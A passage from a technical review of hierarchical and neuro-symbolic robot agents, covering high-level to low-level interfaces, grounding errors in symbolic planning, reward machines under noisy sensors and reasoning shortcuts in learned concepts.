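In exchange, the network learns to recognise useful geometric conditions. Before the four-legged robot can pick up a platform, it must stand within arm's reach. One learned predicate filters out most of the proposed standing positions that are unsuitable. Switching off all such checks during planning cut success on new tasks from 93.2% to 16.8% in Satellites and from 88.4% to 1.4% in the measuring domain. A similar network could probably learn when the car is too close to the box. People can easily name this condition, but its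 exact boundary depends on the gripper, the object and the angle of approach, so writing it down is tedious.

The comparison is limited because, in all ten domains, a person had already written an abstraction good enough to generate the demonstrations. The tests therefore left out domains where nobody can write a good vocabulary, which is where learned predicates would be most valuable. The results show that algorithms can come close to good engineers and save them work, but not how much learning helps where engineers fail.

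### What the high level can pass down

Many newer agents have no operators. Instead, a large vision-language model sends the low level a message that replaces both the abstract state and the operator. The low level can act only on distinctions that the message conveys or that it can detect from its own observations. For the car next to the box, the message could take several forms.

| Interface | Example | What a reader learns |
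|---|---|---|
| Subtask in words | move the box away from the car | the purpose, but not the method |
| Motion in words | move left, then close the gripper | the movement, but not the purpose |
| Coordinates | push the object at [310, 140] | the target, if the image is at hand |
| Program code | if gap(car, box) < 4: push(box) | the condition and the action |
| Latent code | several hundred numbers, or entry 8,112 in a learned list | nothing without further analysis |

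Unlike the other readable forms, code lets the high level calculate new quantities when it needs them. If a perception program returns the positions of objects, the high level can calculate the gap between them, and nobody has to define a predicate for "too close" in advance. The reason for a decision is also visible in the code, so someone who can program can see that a threshold of 4 centimetres is too small and change it.

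Shentu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *From LLMs to Actions*, list several objections to having a language model call ready-made skills in this way. Each skill needs a name that makes sense in language, the robot can't do anything for which there is no skill, and it's hard to decide how much each skill should do. If the skills are very small, the model struggles to combine them into a working sequence, but if they are large, the robot can do only a few things. They add that only the best commercial models of the time wrote good enough code. This last objection is much weaker now that models program far better. The others still apply, because a well-written program cannot make up for a missing skill.

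Plain-language commands don't limit the agent to a fixed list of skills, since the low-level network can accept any sentence. But Shentu and colleagues argue that words are also too narrow. For instance, it would be hard to describe a dance to a robot step by step.

### A vector in place of a command

Latent Codes as Bridges lets the language model pass a learned vector to the low-level policy. The model writes an ordinary reply, for example that it will move the blue cube to the blue moon, and adds a special action token. The vector is the network's internal representation of this token, a long list of numbers that the policy uses as its goal. The language model needs to update the vector only occasionally (every 40 steps in one set of tests), while the policy reacts to each new image.

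Because the vector is continuous, the language model can learn directly from the errors in the robot's movements. The full training objective has three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{movement}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reply}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}}.$$

The first part penalises wrong movements, and the second penalises wrong replies. The third keeps the vector close to a standard encoding of the correct written command. Shentu and colleagues found that they needed this third part to keep the vector in a form the existing policy could use. So even the latent interface depended on language. It started from the meaning of a written command but could deviate from it where this improved the movements.

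In Language Table, a simulated robot pushes coloured blocks, and the new method raised average success on the original tasks from 77% to 80%. In CALVIN, a robot arm has to follow five instructions in a row, and the test used reworded instructions that had not appeared in training.

| Instructions completed in a row | Existing policy | With a language model and latent code |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65.2% | 73.6% |
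| At least 3 | 20.3% | 28.5% |
| All 5 | 6.1% | 9.9% |

These gains may not come from the latent code. The existing policy processed the instructions with a simple text encoder, while the new system used a language model with seven billion parameters, which should handle unfamiliar wording much better. A fairer test would use the same language model throughout and change only what it passes to the policy.

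Shentu and colleagues ran such a test on harder Language Table tasks. In one, the robot had to find the block nearest to a corner and push it to another block of the same colour or shape. They trained the same language model to write the exact command the policy needed. This version did about as well as a policy given the correct command from the start, and the latent code did as well or slightly better. The latent code had a clearer lead when the robot had to sort several blocks in sequence. All these tasks are easy to describe in words, so they don't test the argument about dancing.

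The loss of transparency is easy to overlook because the system still outputs a sentence saying that it will move the blue cube. However, the policy receives only the vector. The sentence and the vector come from the same network and will usually agree, but they are not guaranteed to, and editing the sentence does not change the robot's goal. One could try to interpret the vector by finding the known command closest to it, but this would miss whatever the vector adds to the command, which is the reason for using a vector in the first place.

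### Four interfaces in Minecraft

In *OpenHA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the table-cleaning robot, compared several interfaces on the same set of more than 800 Minecraft tasks. They trained the same vision-language model to produce one of four kinds of message: a skill in words, such as "chop down trees"; a motion, such as "go forward"; an action with coordinates, such as mining the log at a given point on the screen; or one of 15,000 latent codes, which an algorithm had found by compressing recordings of keyboard and mouse input. A smaller network turned each message into key presses and mouse movements. They also trained an agent without a hierarchy, which wrote the key presses and mouse movements directly.

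| Interface | Moving and gathering | Menus and crafting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills in words | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Motions in words | 27.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Coordinates | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Latent codes | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| No hierarchy | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that no interface is best for every task, which is true of individual tasks. The agent with motions killed a sheep nearly every time, and the agent with skills in words chopped down trees in 95% of its attempts. But on average, coordinates beat the other three interfaces in every category, though only narrowly in menus. Coordinates are also a human design, since a person decided that a message should consist of a verb, an object and a point on the screen. Another person can check that point against the image.

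The latent codes outperformed skills described in words on outdoor and combat tasks but not on menu tasks, and they never ranked first. Their weaker results may have little to do with being latent. Each interface had its own low-level network, trained in its own way, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor result came from the message or from the network that carried it out. It does show that an interface is not better simply because an algorithm designed it.

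The motion interface failed in menus because "turn left" cannot specify which item to click, and no amount of training would have helped. A fixed vocabulary causes this kind of loss when it merges situations that need different actions. The other three hierarchical agents also did badly in menus, and the agent without a hierarchy solved about four times as many tasks as the best of them. It had trained on more than twice as much data, which accounts for an unknown part of its lead. But high-level messages may also leave out too much detail for crafting, which requires long series of precise clicks.

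In the second half of their study, Wang and colleagues loosened the interface. In the ordinary hierarchy, the low level chooses the primitive action $a$ from the image $x$ and the message $m$. In what they call a chain of action, the large model first writes the message and then chooses the primitive action itself, with the task instruction $i$ still in view:

$$\text{hierarchy: } P(a \mid x, m) \qquad\qquad \text{chain of action: } P(a \mid x, i, m).$$

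The agent then uses the message more as a note to itself than as a command. With messages that describe motions, this raised success in combat from 4.3% to either 15.8% or 25.6% (two tables in the paper disagree). The agent could now aim at an enemy even when the message, such as "turn left", did not mention one. But it made only about one decision per second, down from nearly four.

Wang and colleagues then trained a single model on motions, coordinates and direct key presses. The form of the message mattered much less for this model, which solved 30% to 35% of the menu tasks with each form, even with motions that could not specify an item.

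An agent can therefore write readable messages with very little loss of performance if it doesn't have to rely on them, but the messages are then less informative. An agent that writes "go forward" and then clicks on the right item in a menu must get the information about the item from somewhere else. The trade-off remains, because the designers have recovered the performance by giving up some of the message's control over behaviour.

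### Readable commands at several levels of detail

In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) kept commands as the means of control but made them more varied. They trained a low-level policy for a real robot arm to follow commands given as tasks, subtasks, small motions, gripper paths, points in the image and combinations of these. For example, the same movement could appear in training as "reach for the carrot", as "move left" or as a path from one pixel to another.

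People had written far too few commands of this kind. Chen and colleagues began with 38,000 task descriptions from an existing collection of robot recordings. Vision programs located the objects and the gripper in each recording, and a language model divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and described each in several styles. This produced almost two million commands without any new robot data. Like the latent code in Shentu and colleagues' system, these commands give the low level more information, but people can read them.

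To find out how much the commands could achieve, the researchers had a person act as the high level, watching the robot and issuing a new command at most once every two seconds. The robot succeeded in nearly 100% of the trials when the person could use all styles of command, and did worse with any single style. Motions were the best single style overall and worked best for tasks about spatial relations. Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the robot could grasp a thing it could not recognise by name. Subtasks in words were reliable for familiar objects but were never the best style.

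For these tabletop tasks, words and coordinates can convey nearly everything the low level needs. This weakens the general case for latent codes, because readable commands can convey more than ordinary subtask commands do. The experiment did not include movements such as dancing or handling cloth, so it doesn't show whether readable commands are enough for those.

A person is a very capable high-level controller, so Chen and colleagues also tested a general vision-language model, Gemini 3.0, in that role on tasks with several steps. The model received recent images and its earlier commands, and could switch to a different style of command when one did not work. It consistently did better than the same model restricted to subtask commands.

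One of the tasks was to put a hammer on a towel, and the robot kept confusing the hammer with a mushroom. The restricted model recognised the error and told the robot to drop the mushroom, but then it could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot went for the mushroom again. With all styles available, the model told the robot to move right and up to the hammer handle. The high level detected the error in both cases, but only the richer interface let it give a correction that the low level could use.

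No command style is reliable in every situation. When the robot had to pick up one of two bananas, a command that included a point sent it to the wrong one, and the model succeeded by switching to motion commands. In another trial, commands to lift a mushroom and to close the gripper on it both failed, and the next option was to point at it. A designer choosing a single style in advance would have made one of these tasks harder.

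### What happens to the plan

More detailed commands are clear individually, but they make it harder to see what the robot will do later. In Chen and colleagues' work, the high level chooses commands one at a time, in response to what the robot has just done, and Gemini reconsiders its choice after every 20 steps. An observer who reads "move right and up" knows what the arm will do next, but not after that. An observer who reads the four-line plan for cleaning the table knows in advance that the robot will push the box, and has time to object.

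Designers can limit this loss by keeping the purpose in the command. An observer can see the reason for the movement in "move right and up to the hammer handle" but would have to guess it from "move right and up" alone. The robot could also display its current subtask above the detailed command. Observers could trust this display only if the subtask restricted which detailed commands the high level could choose, for instance by requiring every motion to end nearer to the hammer.

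The choice of interface thus depends on what people need the symbols for. If they want to check a plan before the robot moves, they need predicates or subtasks that stay fixed for a while, and the robot will do worse on some tasks because the symbols leave out a detail. If they mainly want to understand and correct the robot as it works, a mixture of words and coordinates gives most of the performance without a latent code. If only the result matters and someone can check it afterwards, as with a crafted item in Minecraft, a readable interface is less useful, and the agent without a hierarchy may be the better design.

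## How do grounding errors spread through a plan?

Someone who checks a symbolic plan before the robot moves compares it with the abstract state on the display, which a grounding function produced. If that function got one atom wrong, the planner finds a plan that is valid for the displayed state but not necessarily for the robot's actual situation.

### One wrong atom

Suppose the table-cleaning robot has put the duck in the box, and the car is well clear of it. The gripper is empty, but a shadow falls between the fingers and the classifier for HandEmpty outputs "false". The abstract state is now {InBox(duck, box), OnTable(car)}. Picking up the car requires HandEmpty, putting it in the box requires Holding(car), and wiping requires that no toy is on the table. If pushing the box also requires a free hand, no operator applies. The planner reports that the task is impossible, although the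 robot could easily pick up the car.

Now suppose the opposite error. The robot has lowered the duck into the box, but its fingers have jammed and still grip the toy. The sides of the box hide the fingers from the camera, and the classifier outputs that the hand is empty. The abstract state is {HandEmpty, InBox(duck, box), OnTable(car)}, and the robot displays this plan:

```
PickToyFromTable(car)
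PlaceInBox(car, box)
WipeTable(table)
```

A reader who checks every precondition will find nothing wrong. The pick-up skill begins by opening the fingers, which are stuck, so it stops immediately. The robot takes a new image, but nothing has moved, so the classifier returns the same result, the planner produces the same plan, and the robot tries again.

Merler and colleagues observed both patterns when vision-language models did the grounding. In a block-stacking task, a model wrongly judged that an orange block was not at the top of its column. The planner rejected a necessary move and found no other plan, so the attempt ended. In a household task, a model classified an open window as closed, so the robot tried to open it and failed. Such an error can make the robot repeat the same impossible action indefinitely.

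The dead end is easier to notice because the robot has no plan. A simple rule that a hand must be either empty or holding something would also catch it, since the abstract state contains neither HandEmpty nor any Holding atom. The rule would miss the jammed gripper, whose abstract state is false but consistent.

Errors about effects and goals spread differently. If the classifier marks Holding(car) true after the gripper has missed the car, the next action, PlaceInBox, relies on a precondition that is false. If the classifier fails to detect the brown smear and marks Clean(table) true, the planner leaves out the wiping step. The robot then stops with the table still dirty and every goal atom marked true, and nothing triggers a new plan because no action has failed.

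### How accurate does grounding have to be?

A single attempt at one of Merler and colleagues' tasks can require up to 120 answers about predicates. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the attempt, the robot succeeds with probability $p^{120}$:

| Accuracy of each answer | Chance that all 120 are right |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89% |
| 99% | 30% |
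| 95% | 0.2% |

A classifier with 99% accuracy would be excellent for most purposes, but here it would fail in seven attempts out of ten.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model makes no errors in 95% of rooms but is wrong 20% of the time in the 5% that are badly lit. Its overall accuracy is still 99%, but it succeeds in about 95% of attempts, compared with 30% if its errors were independent, and it almost always fails in a badly lit room. Errors can also fall where they do the most harm, as in Raman and colleagues' adversarial case.

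Some answers don't affect the plan. If the robot wrongly concludes that a cupboard across the room is open, its plan for the toys stays the same. If only 30 of the 120 answers affect the plan, 99% accuracy per answer gives a 74% chance of success.

The robot may also be able to check each atom more than once. If it takes the majority result of three independent looks, each 95% accurate, accuracy per atom rises to 99.3%, and the chance of getting all 120 atoms right rises from 0.2% to 42%. But repeated looks at an unchanged scene are not independent. If the jammed fingers are hidden from the camera in one image, they will be hidden in the next one too, unless the robot moves the camera or the arm.

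### Testing vision models as grounders

ViPlan, a benchmark by Merler and colleagues, measures how much these errors matter by comparing two ways of using the same vision-language model. As a grounder, the model only answers yes-no questions about predicates, and a classical planner chooses the actions. As a direct planner, the model chooses the actions itself from the image.

The benchmark has two domains, each with 75 tasks at three levels of difficulty. In Blocksworld, the agent rearranges three to six coloured blocks in columns, and everything is in view. In the household domain, a simulated robot does chores such as sorting books, locking windows and putting away groceries, and many objects are out of view. The simulator carries out each household action directly, so failures in low-level skills have little effect on the results.

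A grounder works in a loop:

1. The model answers a question about every possible atom, which gives the initial abstract state.
2. The planner finds a plan.
3. Before each action, the model checks the preconditions. After the action, it checks the effects.
4. If an answer differs from what the operator predicts, the model reads the whole state again and the planner makes a new plan.

The direct planner also works in a loop, carrying out one action and then deciding again. Each time, it receives the image, the goal, the available actions and a list of its earlier actions, including which ones failed. This makes the comparison fairer than DKPROMPT, an earlier comparison that found a large advantage for symbols in five household tasks. According to Merler and colleagues, DKPROMPT let the symbolic system replan but made the direct planner stick to its original plan.

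In the household domain, the simulator also gives both methods correct information about anything out of view, which a real robot would have to gather itself.

Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and selected five for the full test: InternVL3.5 38B, InternVL3 78B, Qwen3-VL 32B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemma-3 27B. The first row below gives averages over these five models and four variants of each method. The other rows give results for two OpenAI models with the basic variants.

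| Models | Blocksworld, grounder | Blocksworld, direct planner | Household, grounder | Household, direct planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 46% | 9% | 5% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 11% | 5% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 13% | 5% | 55% |

So symbols greatly improved results in one domain and made them much worse in the other. Task difficulty also affected results in both domains. In Blocksworld, the open grounders solved 67% of the simple tasks but only 24% of the hard ones.

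The newest model tested, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so the gap in Blocksworld may have narrowed since then. Requiring GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before answering raised its success as a direct planner in Blocksworld from 11% to 48%. Merler and colleagues report no such run for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help the five open models, and it made direct planning worse in the household domain.

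### Why average accuracy is misleading

On the hard Blocksworld tasks, the 8-billion- and 38-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5 both answered 98% of the questions correctly, but the smaller model solved only 8% of the tasks, while the larger solved 60%.

Most of the difference probably comes from a single predicate, whether a block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. The agent can move only clear blocks. The larger model judged this correctly every time and the smaller one 81% of the time. With six blocks and four columns, a full reading of the scene takes 84 answers, and only 6 of them are about clear blocks, so getting a fifth of those wrong lowers the average by little more than one percentage point. Another 24 answers are about which column is to the left or right of which. Both models got these right, but no action depends on them. The smaller model was slightly better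 at judging which block is on which (98% against 95%).

A designer who knows this can avoid the weak question. Merler and colleagues note that "clear" could be a derived predicate, since a block is clear if no other block is on it. With six blocks, deriving it for one block takes five answers about On. If each answer were 98% accurate and the errors were independent, all five would be right about 90% of the time, which is better than the 81% the smaller model achieved by answering directly.

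In the household domain, the answers were much worse. With the basic method, the five open models were right between 46% and 80% of the time, depending on the model and the difficulty. At 70% accuracy, ten answers in a row would all be right only 3% of the time. The models did better on "holding" and "inside", but even the strongest stayed below 90% on "next to", "open" and "reachable". Merler and colleagues point out that whether an object is next to another, or within reach, depends partly on interpretation. People rarely need an exact boundary for such words, but an operator requires a yes-or-no answer.

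The household rules also show how one wrong atom can block its own correction. The robot needs Reachable(bowl) to be true before it can grasp the bowl, and false before it can drive there, since driving to something within reach is pointless. If the model wrongly judges a distant bowl to be reachable, the planner tries an impossible grasp and rules out the drive that would make it possible. A direct planner can respond to the failed grasp by driving to the bowl, without first revising a judgment about reachability, but direct planners in both domains sometimes repeated an impossible action or alternated between two of them.

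### Planning without looking

Merler and colleagues then replaced every image with a blank one and left the text unchanged. They did this with InternVL3.5 38B.

| Method and domain | Normal images | Blank images |
|---|---|---|
| Grounder, Blocksworld | 83% | 0% |
| Direct planner, Blocksworld | 16% | 4% |
| Grounder, household | 4% | 0% |
| Direct planner, household | 24% | 24% |

The direct planner did as well in the household without the image. Common sense and the written information about objects out of view were often enough to work out that a robot has to go to a drawer, open it and take something out. Without the image, success rose from 44% to 64% on the simple tasks, but fell from 20% to zero on the hard ones. At least for this model, then, the direct planner's lead in the household comes largely from needing less perception, not from better perception. A grounder has to answer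 every question from the image.

A direct planner's output is also readable because it lists named actions, but it contains no abstract state. An observer can see that the robot plans to open a drawer, but not whether it has classified the drawer as closed. A grounder at least records its mistake about the window as a specific wrong answer, which a person could correct.

### What replanning can repair

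Replanning works well when the model can see that an action has failed. In an early version of the Blocksworld test, Merler and colleagues made one action in ten fail at random. The two best open grounders solved about as many tasks as they did without these failures. After a failed move, the block was visibly still in its old place, so the model detected the mismatch and the planner tried again.

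When the model's own answer is wrong, a new plan is based on the same mistake. Merler and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the model a memory. After a problem, the prompt listed the earlier questions and answers and warned that some of them might be wrong. Average success barely changed, staying at 47% in Blocksworld and going from 4% to 5% in the household environment.

Part of the reason may be that the researchers ran the models in a deterministic setting, where the same question about the same image gets the same answer. The memory changed the prompt, but it did not give the model a new view of the scene or show which answer was wrong. A person watching the robot could spot the wrong answer if the robot displayed its atoms.

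### When one wrong label changes the past

HandEmpty describes the present, so the robot can read it again from the next image. Errors in symbols that record past events are harder to correct.

A reward machine keeps such a record. It is a finite-state machine, which means a small set of states with arrows between them, and each arrow has a condition written in symbols. At step $t$, the grounding function outputs the set $L_t$ of symbols that are true, and the machine moves from its current state $u_t$ to

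$$u_{t+1} = \delta(u_t, L_t).$$

Each arrow also carries a reward. One final state stands for success and another for failure. The agent chooses its actions based on both what it observes and the machine's state, so the machine serves as its memory of the task.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a grid of 108 squares that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The reward machine starts in a state that could be named "no coffee", moves to "has coffee" when the agent reaches a coffee machine, and moves to "done" when the agent then reaches the office.

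If the coffee sensor gives a false alarm, the state machine moves to "has coffee" and stays there even if all later readings are correct, because no transition leads back. The agent then goes to the office without coffee, and the state machine records a success. A missed detection is less serious here, because the agent can visit the coffee machine again. False alarms become likely over a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is about 40%.

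The agent can avoid committing itself by keeping a probability for each state of the machine. These probabilities form its belief, $b_t$. If $P_t(L)$ is the probability that exactly the symbols in $L$ are true at step $t$, the new belief in state $u'$ is the total probability of all the ways to get there:

$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u,\,L \,:\, \delta(u,L)=u'} b_t(u)\, P_t(L).$$

Parac and colleagues work through a case with a sensor that is right 99% of the time. Only 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine, so even this sensor gives about one false alarm for every two real detections. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the coffee is really there is

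$$\frac{0.99 \times \tfrac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \tfrac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \tfrac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

An agent that treats the report as a fact will be wrong about a third of the time, but one that receives the belief as an input can learn to act on the uncertainty, for example by visiting the other coffee machine before going to the office.

### How beliefs go wrong

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) explained in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* why neither rounding nor simple belief tracking is enough. Rounding treats a symbol as true if its probability is at least 50%. In one of their examples, a car must not cross an intersection on red, but it cannot see the light while reversing. Because the light is green more often than red, rounding always yields "not red" while the car reverses. The car therefore has an incentive to reverse through the intersection instead of waiting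 for green.

The belief formula above has a different flaw, because it counts every reading as new evidence. Suppose a robot is outside a kitchen where the dishes have a one-in-three chance of already being clean. After ten steps in the corridor, the formula gives a probability of $1-(2/3)^{10}$, or 98%, that the dishes were clean at some point. The correct figure is still one in three, since the robot has seen nothing new and the dishes have not changed.

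In a mining game, agents that used this formula usually learned to dig in the same square over and over. Each dig raised their belief that they had found gold, even though the first dig had already settled whether the square contained any. Training can therefore lead an agent to seek out situations where its symbols are wrong, so errors occur more often than a test of the grounding function alone would suggest.

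Li and colleagues' solution was to train a neural network with a memory to predict the machine's state from everything the agent has observed and done. In simulated versions of the traffic and kitchen tasks, their agent did about as well as one that was told the true state. Rounding failed completely in the traffic task, as did simple belief tracking in the kitchen. But Parac and colleagues point out that the network needs correct labels during training, so a perfect grounding function must be available for at least that long.

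### Learning a machine from noisy labels

Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, does without correct labels and learns the reward machine as well. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. During each attempt, it records the probability of every symbol at every step.
2. It turns each record into ten possible histories by drawing "true" or "false" at random with those probabilities.
3. A logic-based learning program searches for a simple machine that fits the histories, giving more weight to those that turn up often.
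4. The agent practises with this machine and its beliefs. If the beliefs at the end of the attempts disagree too much with the actual outcomes, the program looks for a better machine.

The method depends on knowing for certain whether each attempt succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information.

The experiments used sensors with a confidence of 100%, 90% and 80%, where confidence is the probability that a reported event is real. The noise is milder than it sounds. Coffee machines are so rare on the coffee grid that a sensor there has to be about 99.5% accurate to reach 80% confidence. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first event in a task was noisy, or both the coffee and mail sensors when the agent could collect these in either order.

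Prob-IRM learned to fetch coffee, and to fetch both coffee and mail, at all three noise levels (100%, 90% and 80% confidence). It eventually performed about as well as an agent given a correct hand-written machine, but took longer to learn. It also learned to visit four places in order at 100% and 90% confidence, but did worse at 80%, where one of the five runs was particularly difficult. In a game with continuous movement, it learned all three tasks, which required touching balls of certain colours in a certain order. An older method that treats every label as correct solved most of the tasks with perfect sensors, but did much worse with noisy ones.

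Agents still struggled with long tasks. At 80% confidence, they did well when they had to visit up to three places, worse with four and very badly with five. If each report has an 80% chance of being real, three are all real 51% of the time and five only 33% of the time, so the learning program gets fewer correct histories of success as tasks get longer.

Rounding could work, but only with the right threshold. In the coffee task, when reports had 80% confidence, a threshold of 70% led to good performance, but a threshold of 90% rejected every report and left the program with nothing to learn from.

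In one test, where all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. The hand-written machine had an arrow straight from "no coffee" to "done", in case the coffee and the office were in the same place, and a little of the belief moved along this arrow at every step. The program ends an attempt once the belief in a final state reaches 50%, so some attempts ended too early. In the learned machine, belief in "done" built up more slowly. The hand-written rules were correct for perfect symbols but poorly suited to noisy ones, and an engineer could easily overlook this problem.

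These results do not show that belief tracking would make up for the errors of the household grounders in ViPlan, which were wrong far more often. In a harder test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers of very uneven quality. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than an agent with the hand-written machine, but both fell short of the best possible performance.

Prob-IRM also uses the simple belief formula, with the flaw that Li and colleagues described. If the agent stays on the same square and the coffee sensor keeps reporting coffee, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%. Parac and colleagues saw little effect of this in their experiments. It could matter more with a camera that mistakes a water cooler for a coffee machine, because the error would recur in every image. If a robot displayed "has coffee: 65%" instead of "has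 coffee", an observer would know what to check. But after three images of the water cooler, the display would read 96%, and the observer would have little reason to check.

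## Can a symbol keep its name and lose its meaning?

If a robot mistakes a water cooler for a coffee machine, it will arrive at the office without coffee, so its failures eventually reveal the mistake. Other mistakes about what a symbol means go undetected because every outcome is still correct.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network takes the dashcam image and outputs a truth value for each of two concepts, Pedestrian and RedLight, and a fixed rule turns these values into "stop" or "go". People label the training images only with the right decision, because labelling every concept is expensive. Suppose the network learns to output RedLight whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian. The car then stops whenever it should, but when there is a pedestrian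 and no red light, it gives a red light as the reason for stopping.

This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still yields correct outputs in training. Unlike with the random grounding errors of the previous section, more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the right and wrong assignments lead to the same decision in every image.

### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

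The number of such assignments is easy to work out if the network always gives the same symbol values for the same true situation.

| True situation | Right decision | Symbol values that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Red light only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Both | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, or both |

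The first row allows one choice and each of the others allows three, so $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ assignments get every decision right, but only one of them has the correct symbols in every row. In general, a decision that follows from $M$ combinations of symbols multiplies the count by $M^M$. With a third reason to stop, such as an obstacle, seven combinations would lead to "stop" and the count would be $7^7$, or 823,543.

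Now suppose each detector can respond only to its own concept, and all four situations occur in training. Let $p(1)$ be the output of the pedestrian detector when there is a pedestrian and $p(0)$ its output when there is none, and define $r(1)$ and $r(0)$ the same way for red lights.

1. With neither present, the car must go, so $p(0) = 0$ and $r(0) = 0$.
2. With only a pedestrian present, it must stop. Since $r(0) = 0$, this requires $p(1) = 1$.
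3. With only a red light present, it must stop. Since $p(0) = 0$, this requires $r(1) = 1$.

Only the correct assignment remains, with both detectors right in every case. But if pedestrians in the training images only cross at red lights, the second step no longer works, and a pedestrian detector that never fires would pass. If each detector can respond to just one concept but nothing determines which one, the two can also swap meanings.

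The first condition is hard to meet on a real road, where both detectors receive the whole image. Designers would first have to crop each object out of the image, using boxes drawn by people or by another program that makes its own mistakes.

### A new rule exposes the old symbols

Marconato and colleagues then imagine putting the network into an ambulance. The ambulance is allowed to pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. If the network labels a pedestrian as a red light, the ambulance drives on.

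Of the 27 assignments that worked for the ordinary rule, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another eight would only make it stop needlessly at a red light, and four would get every emergency decision right. The new rule is fine and the program applies it correctly, so an engineer who checks the rule will find no fault. A formal proof that the car always stops for the symbol Pedestrian would also be valid, but it wouldn't guarantee that the car stops for actual pedestrians.

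A symbol can also lose its meaning later. If engineers add a rule about stop signs and continue training on decisions alone, the network may start to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing, because both mean "stop".

### Where shortcuts come from and how to find them

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes:

- The rule may give the same output for different combinations of concepts. A rule with a separate output for each combination would allow no shortcuts.
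- The training data may leave out situations that would tell two assignments apart.
- The training objective may not penalise wrong concepts.
- The network may be flexible enough to learn the wrong assignment.

Since the first two causes are properties of the task, engineers can look for shortcuts before training. The program countrss translates the task into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the possible assignments, then estimates the number of solutions. Another procedure checks whether any shortcut exists.

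After training, the most reliable test is to compare the network's concepts with labels from people. Without such labels, engineers can train several networks and see where their concepts disagree, which is a warning sign. Agreement is only weak evidence that the concepts are right, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

### What the remedies cost

The remedies differ mainly in how much people have to supply.

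| Remedy | What people supply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | concept labels, in the worst case for every combination | ten concepts already have 1,024 combinations |
| Compare images with labelled examples of each concept | a few labels per concept | the network must represent each concept's images as a distinct group |
| Train on several tasks at once | the right decision for each task | the tasks must tell the concepts apart |
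| Add rules | expert time, but no labels | some rules, such as addition, leave nothing to add |
| Process each object separately | no concept labels, but often the objects' locations | the scene must consist of separable objects |
| Reconstruct the image from the concepts | no labels | swaps survive, and street scenes are hard to reconstruct |
| Encourage varied concept predictions | no labels | no guarantee of fewer shortcuts |

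In the driving example, the emergency rule could serve as a second training task. Only four of the 27 assignments get both rules right, and they differ only in whether the network reports a red light when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither decision. An expert could instead add the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. A network that detects green lights could no longer label a pedestrian in front of a green light as RedLight, provided such images occur in training.

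The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from pictures of digits and simple shapes. Marconato and colleagues list results for only four of them on BDD-OIA, a driving task with dashcam images. None of the four, not even labelling the concepts, prevented all shortcuts.

People need fewer labels if they focus on the uncertain concepts. A method called bears trains a small group of networks, usually five to ten, to make the right decisions while differing in the concepts they learn. The networks' predictions will differ for Pedestrian and RedLight but match for green lights, so a person can label just the first two.

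A single network often cannot represent uncertainty about what its symbols mean, because many designs treat the concepts as independent given the image. Suppose the image shows a pedestrian, and the training leaves open whether to label it "pedestrian only" or "red light only". The network should give each label a probability of 50%. But two independent detectors at 50% each also give a 25% probability to "neither", in which case the agent would drive on.

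### Shortcuts in agents that act

Nearly all of this theory covers prediction tasks, in which a network receives one input and is trained on the right answer. Marconato and colleagues found only a few studies of agents. In one, an agent had to reach a pickaxe and a gem in either order, and then a door, while avoiding lava. It learned what the symbols meant from its rewards, using a version of the reward machine from the previous section.

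Because the order of the first two items made no difference, the agent could call the gem "pickaxe" and the pickaxe "gem". An algorithm that counts shortcuts found an extremely large number in the task descriptions that researchers commonly use for such agents. The shortcuts did not harm learning on a single task, since the agent still told all the relevant objects apart. They cause errors when someone reuses the symbols for a new task. If an agent with swapped names is told to "fetch the gem", it will return with a pickaxe.

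SDRL avoided this problem because Lyu and colleagues wrote its grounding function by hand. The table-cleaning robot is more at risk because its classifiers learn from how a predicate should change. If the robot's fingers always close around a toy, "the fingers are open" changes in the same pattern as HandEmpty. The classifier named HandEmpty could then learn to detect open fingers instead, and the mistake would show only when the fingers closed on nothing.

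### Extra information in a concept's value

Labelling the concepts makes such swaps much less likely, and a concept bottleneck model usually has these labels. The first part of the model predicts a value for each named concept. The second part, the head, makes the decision from those values alone. When researchers train both parts together, they minimise

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{concepts}} + L_{\text{decision}},$$

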